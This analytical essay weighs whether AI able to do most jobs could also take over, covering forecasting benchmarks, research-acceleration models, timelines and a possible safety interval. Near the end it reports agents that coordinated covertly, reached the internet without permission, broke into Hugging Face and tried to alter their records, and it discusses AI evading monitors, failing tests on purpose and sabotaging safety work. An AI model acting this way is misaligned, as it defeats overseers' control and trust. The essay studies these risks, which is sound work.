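Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores from its benchmark ForecastBench, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, scored 0.081. The best model in the comparison, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year.

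That would put AI level with some of the best human forecasters. It would still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Forecasting is also just one part of strategy. A planner has to think of possible actions as well as estimate how each would turn out and, unlike a forecaster, may face opponents who change their behaviour to defeat the plan.

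| Test | Opponents | Time the plan covers |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | Fixed rules | One game |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated traders | One simulated year |
| Diplomacy | People | A few hours |
| Payne's crises | Other AI models | One simulated crisis |
| ForecastBench | None | Up to the date of the event |

No test in the table combines human opponents with a plan that lasts months. Researchers could come closer by giving an AI and a team of professionals the same budget and a goal that only one of them can achieve, such as winning a contested market. Such a contest would be slow and expensive, and one result would prove little because luck would play such a large part.

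### How the three jobs compare

Each of these tests sets its own standard, so their scores can't be compared directly. OpenAI's safety ratings offer a rough comparison of hacking with AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models as High in cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI has since rated both Astra models Critical for hacking, a level above High, and AISI says its results support this. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind also judged its Gemini 4 Argon to have reached neither of its warning levels for AI research. The companies define these levels separately for each danger, so a High rating for hacking may take less ability than one for self-improvement. Still, the ratings, like the tests, suggest that AI is better at hacking than at AI research.

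AI is also better at hacking than at most ordinary paid work. It now takes over a hardened network in every completed run, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% in July. The GDPval score of 74% is closer, but its tasks are unusually well defined. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff judged the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%, and Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its work.

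In the earlier toy model, hacking is therefore easier for AI than the typical job. This is consistent with the generality premise, which allows some of the three jobs to be automated early. But it means that a government that waited for broad labor automation before worrying about AI hackers would be too late.

AI research is harder to compare with ordinary work, because AI seems to be better at research engineering than at much ordinary work but worse at research judgement. In research tests, agents stopped too early, misjudged their own work, lost track of instructions and kept going with a bad plan. But similar failures occur in ordinary jobs. Epoch's researcher rejected an AI's article because of its many small errors, and Mollick had to tell Fable 5.2 that its literature course was joyless. An AI with these faults could not do most jobs without supervision. If broad labor automation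 requires developers to fix them, it should also bring much of what AI lacks as a researcher, as the generality premise predicts.

The main reason to doubt this is that judgement may not carry over from one field to another. Redwood's author thinks that judgement currently doesn't transfer very well, and that it comes mostly from pretraining or from practice in the same field. If so, an AI could learn to recognise a good audit or lesson plan but not a good experiment. But AI companies want to automate their own research, so the premise may hold for research even if AI has to learn judgement one field at a time.

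Ordinary work would teach an AI some of the skills that strategy needs, such as pursuing a goal for months, negotiating and changing a plan that isn't working, and the vending machine tests suggest that models are improving at these. But it would give the AI much less practice against people who are trying to stop it. If judgement transfers well, an AI that could run companies would probably also be a capable strategist in a conflict. If it doesn't, strategy is the ability AI would be most likely to lack when it can do most other work. The existing tests are too unlike a real conflict to show which is true.

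## Forecasts of which capability comes first

The takeover argument looks weakest in its assumption that an AI that can do most jobs would also be good at strategy. Its defenders can reply that AI research, unlike hacking and planning, is the work of giving AI new abilities, so an AI that could do research but was poor at strategy could help build a successor that was good at strategy. The argument would then need to assume only that an AI that can do most jobs can also do AI research.

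That is much easier to satisfy. In the earlier toy model, an AI that can do 80% of jobs has an 80% chance of being able to do a given typical job, but a 51% chance of being able to do all three. If the jobs are harder for AI than most, the chances are 44% for one and 8% for all three.

The repaired argument doesn't require a secret project, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own research and would build the more capable successor for commercial reasons. But its conclusion is weaker, because broad labor automation would mean only that AI might be able to take over after more research, not that it could do so immediately. How long that would take depends on how fast automated research can go.

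### The research loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how research could feed on itself:

1. AI systems become good enough to do research that people used to do.
2. The company runs a great many of them, which enlarges its research workforce.
3. This workforce finds better algorithms and training methods, and uses them to build AI that is more capable or cheaper to run.
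4. The company puts the new AI to work on research, and the workforce grows again.

They concentrate on software because a better model can start work almost immediately, while better chips need factories that take years to build.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that models use on research tasks of up to eight hours. They assume that AI with expert skill would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be too optimistic for the first such systems.

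A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, then in the model that Chan and colleagues use

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. The number λ sets how much extra researchers add to progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

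Averaging estimates for three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

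In the toy model with ρ at 0.7, an AI whose general level rises by one unit a year takes about 18 months to go from being able to do half of all jobs to being able to do 99% of them. If its level rises ten times as fast, it takes about eight weeks, and a missing skill might then delay a takeover by very little.

These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three fields, the plausible range for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model has learned to predict text, and including them would raise the ratio.

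Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one way that growth in computing could distort the figures. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If computing stopped growing, researchers would no longer get these gains. Davidson thinks the problem is real but probably minor, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time.

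### Computing for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this would probably stop the loop early. Whether it does depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In American manufacturing, one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily they can replace each other, is 0.7. If AI research were similar, and researchers and chips started out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

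*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also ties progress closely to computing. In its model, the length of tasks AI can do grows in proportion to computing power, so AI would improve more slowly if companies built fewer data centres. But the model assumes that spending on computing drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone from the start.

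Anthropic's experience suggests that ever-larger training runs matter less than outsiders thought. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much computing in about 16 hours by running them all at full speed. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that progress may keep accelerating as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

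AI research may still need a lot of computing. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the field's most important resource, and a company may run a great many experiments before it settles on one efficient training run.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace is the best evidence so far on how much AI researchers add. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing matter equally in finding algorithms, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because each new idea is also harder to find, she raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's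 staff informally report about twelve times.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of this acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers became much more productive would want to give them more computing for experiments, and that would speed up research too. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra computing brings AI's share below 50%, compared with METR's tentative 80%. If the share were exactly half, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast as without AI, while METR's figure implies about 1.7 times.

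Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) That counts against Erdil and Barnett, who had pointed out that automating parts of research had brought no dramatic acceleration by early 2025. But Tadepalli's calculation suggests that Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck partly by adding computing power, which companies can't do as fast as they can copy software.

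### Data for the missing skill

AI could speed up research enormously and still struggle to produce the strategic skill that a takeover needs. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have worked around this limit on tasks where a computer can check a model's attempts, but strategies are much harder to check.

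Researchers could build simulated governments and rivals for a model to practise against, but the model might learn the weaknesses of the simulation instead of how people behave.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compared a newly trained superintelligent AI to an extraordinarily bright graduate. It would be the best candidate for any entry-level job, but might not be ready to run Apple, which takes experience of the company and relationships of trust. Ord guessed that reaching senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the AI could pool their experience, but even a large number of them couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet.

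One reply is that automated researchers would also look for ways to learn from less data. People become good strategists after seeing only a modest number of conflicts, so learning strategy can't require a very large amount of data. If AI research produced an equally efficient learner, it might become a good strategist from histories and a few months of ordinary business. The repaired argument depends more on achieving this efficiency than on the speed of research.

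Each round also takes time, since large training runs can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this can improve the model.

### Takeover before mass automation

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, predicts that AI will be able to take over before it has actually automated most of the tasks that take a remote expert a few days. Putting AI to work across an economy takes time and effort, and it requires developers to release their best systems widely, which he doubts they will do. By the time AI has replaced people at those tasks, he expects it to be capable of projects that take people months.

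Kokotajlo's prediction compares AI's ability to take over with its deployment in most jobs. He accepts that AI will be *able* to do tasks of a few days before it can do projects of several months. His prediction is therefore compatible with AI becoming able to do most remote work first and able to take over later, with most people still employed throughout.

The prediction is plausible because a company can automate its own research without finding customers or changing how other firms work. Chan and colleagues warn that much of this automation could happen out of public view.

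A takeover would still require some deployment. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo says he worries less about AI escaping and copying itself than about people voluntarily giving power to AI whose goals are wrong. In that scenario, AI would need to hold important positions in companies or governments, but it wouldn't need to have replaced nurses or accountants.

### Research first, then everything else

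Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, defines three milestones by what would happen if every person in a field suddenly stopped working.

| Milestone | What removing people would do |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall drastically, but machines could just keep producing something |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the machines were removed |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Automation has not reached even adequacy in farming. Tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive, but without people to run them, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. In chess, automation has reached supremacy. A person working with a chess program can at best accept all its moves, so the person is only a hindrance.

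Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research and may have already reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and supremacy might follow within another year.

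This order relies directly on the repaired argument. Cotra expects the AI that comes out of this process to learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. Adequacy in AI production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

At Cotra's milestone of supremacy in production, people would be worse than useless at achieving any physical goal, and every country would rely on a fully automated army. Cotra says it would then be "trivial" for AI to take over the world. That is hard to dispute, but a takeover would need far less, since AI might seize power while it still relied on people for physical work. Her milestones put a fairly convincing upper limit on when AI could take over, but they don't show how much earlier it could happen.

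Anthropic is more cautious about whether research will reach this point. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that it is not inevitable that it will. Anthropic's engineers were by then shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, but code is only one part of research.

### Ordinary work before full research automation

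Erdil and Barnett expect nearly the opposite order. They think AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, because research needs a wider range of abilities than most people assume. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do, such as writing papers and grant applications, require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of these six was among the five most important tasks. Tasks that required more included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks in 12 research occupations, and it classified many as requiring more than abstract reasoning.

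They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most routine work too. Developers can also earn more by automating ordinary work, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development.

If AI automates many jobs before it transforms science, a sceptic could accept step 1 of the takeover argument and still deny that AI can do the research needed to fill its gaps. People would also get a long and very visible warning, because waves of automation would disrupt the labour market first.

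Unlike medical scientists, AI researchers do almost all their work digitally, so AI needs no robots to do it. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate this work before most other work, because its results are often easy to measure and AI companies have unusually good data on how their own staff do it. A company may also value faster research because it helps to beat competitors, even if the direct savings on wages are small.

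The objection is weaker for the parts of research that would be automated last. AI already does much of the engineering but is poor at choosing ideas and judging its own results. If this lack of judgement also holds AI back in other desk jobs, then AI could become able to do all of research and most desk work at around the same time, with physical work coming later. This mixture of the two orders fits the tests of current AI better than either order alone.

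### A useful interval

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* considers a possible "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to speed up safety work greatly but still unable to disempower humanity, given the defences in place. People could use this AI to develop better ways of controlling AI, measure risks and help governments or companies agree to slow down.

AI seems likely to be able to do most jobs before it can take over if takeover requires much more than professional skill. An AI can be useful by finding flaws in a monitoring system, but to take over it would also have to get past that system, obtain its own servers and withstand people's efforts to stop it. Better security would widen the gap between the two by raising the level of ability needed for a takeover, so the same AI might be dangerous at a careless company but not at a careful one.

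Automated research could make the interval very short. If progress were ten times as fast, an interval of two years at today's pace would shrink to about ten weeks. Safety researchers could speed up too, but properly testing a new defence might take longer than that. A company could gain time by using its AI for safety work while limiting its use for building more capable models, provided its competitors did the same.

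Kaplan describes a proposal of this kind by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would each set a limit based on how well a model predicts text and on other measures, and would not exceed it until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

People would also have to trust work done by AI that they don't fully control. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. People found out and no takeover followed, so current AI may well be in Carlsmith's interval. But agents that behave this way could also sabotage the safety research that is meant to happen during that interval. A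 defence that works on AI that can't take over may also fail once AI can, especially if it has been waiting for a better opportunity.

### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead maintain, estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, arrives when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In Cotra's terms, this is roughly parity in programming. Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a similar milestone for research, which leads to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

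One way to estimate the first date is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If U is the current speedup, U_AC is the speedup that an Automated Coder would give, and U − 1 doubles every D months, then

months until Automated Coder = D·log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U − 1))

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives about 21 months later, in May 2028. The date is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the speedup in August was only 1.2, the upper end of what METR measured in an earlier study, the date is a year later. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

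The forecasters combine this estimate with estimates based on METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, then apply their own judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update show that their median forecasts moved earlier during the year.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
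| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around these medians are wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They infer from the report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their forecasts from the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large. Tadepalli disputes the 1.7 figure, and if he is right, part of this latest shift was a mistake.

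Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In July, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for AI that could take over, and would at least double the speed of scientific progress, was 2038. Barnett and Erdil agree on the order but not on the timing. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Barnett expects AI to drive substantial economic growth in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expects this to take 30 to 35 years or more. All of these estimates predate 2026.

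Large surveys give even later dates, which depend strongly on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all labour to be automated until 2116. Slow deployment could explain part of the 69-year gap, but rewording a question about the same milestone can also move answers by 10 to 15 years.

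### How much weight the forecasts can bear

A forecast is a judgement about what existing evidence implies, so it adds little new evidence unless the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. No one has yet had a chance to build such a record on takeover capability. Shorter-term predictions offer some guidance, and those in the AI 2027 scenario erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed the scenario described, which they raised to about 75% after more data came in. By November, their reading of METR's report put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario.

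Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all relied on the same METR report in November, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it. Most of these forecasts are about AI research, so inferring takeover capability from them requires the sufficiency premise as well as the repair. Ord's is an exception because he defines his milestone partly by the ability to take over.

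The order in which these capabilities arrive may be easier to check than the dates. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. If AI came to lead nearly all research while still failing most projects in the Remote Labor Index, Cotra's order would look right. The evidence would favour Erdil and Barnett if AI's share of research stopped growing while it mastered one ordinary occupation after another.

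Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. The computing figures would help settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. If progress kept accelerating while the computing power used for experiments stayed level, the research loop would look much stronger.

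Kokotajlo's prediction needs a more direct test, because employment figures don't measure what a company's internal AI can do. Independent testers could have a company's best internal models try to attack a defended network and evade a monitor, then compare the results with how much work AI has taken over outside the company. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, and the same may be true of the abilities needed for a takeover.

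If AI produced safety research that people could verify, but kept failing when testers asked it to get past the company's defences, that would be evidence for Carlsmith's interval. The interval would be close to ending once the AI began to pass those tests, or once testers could no longer tell whether it was failing on purpose.
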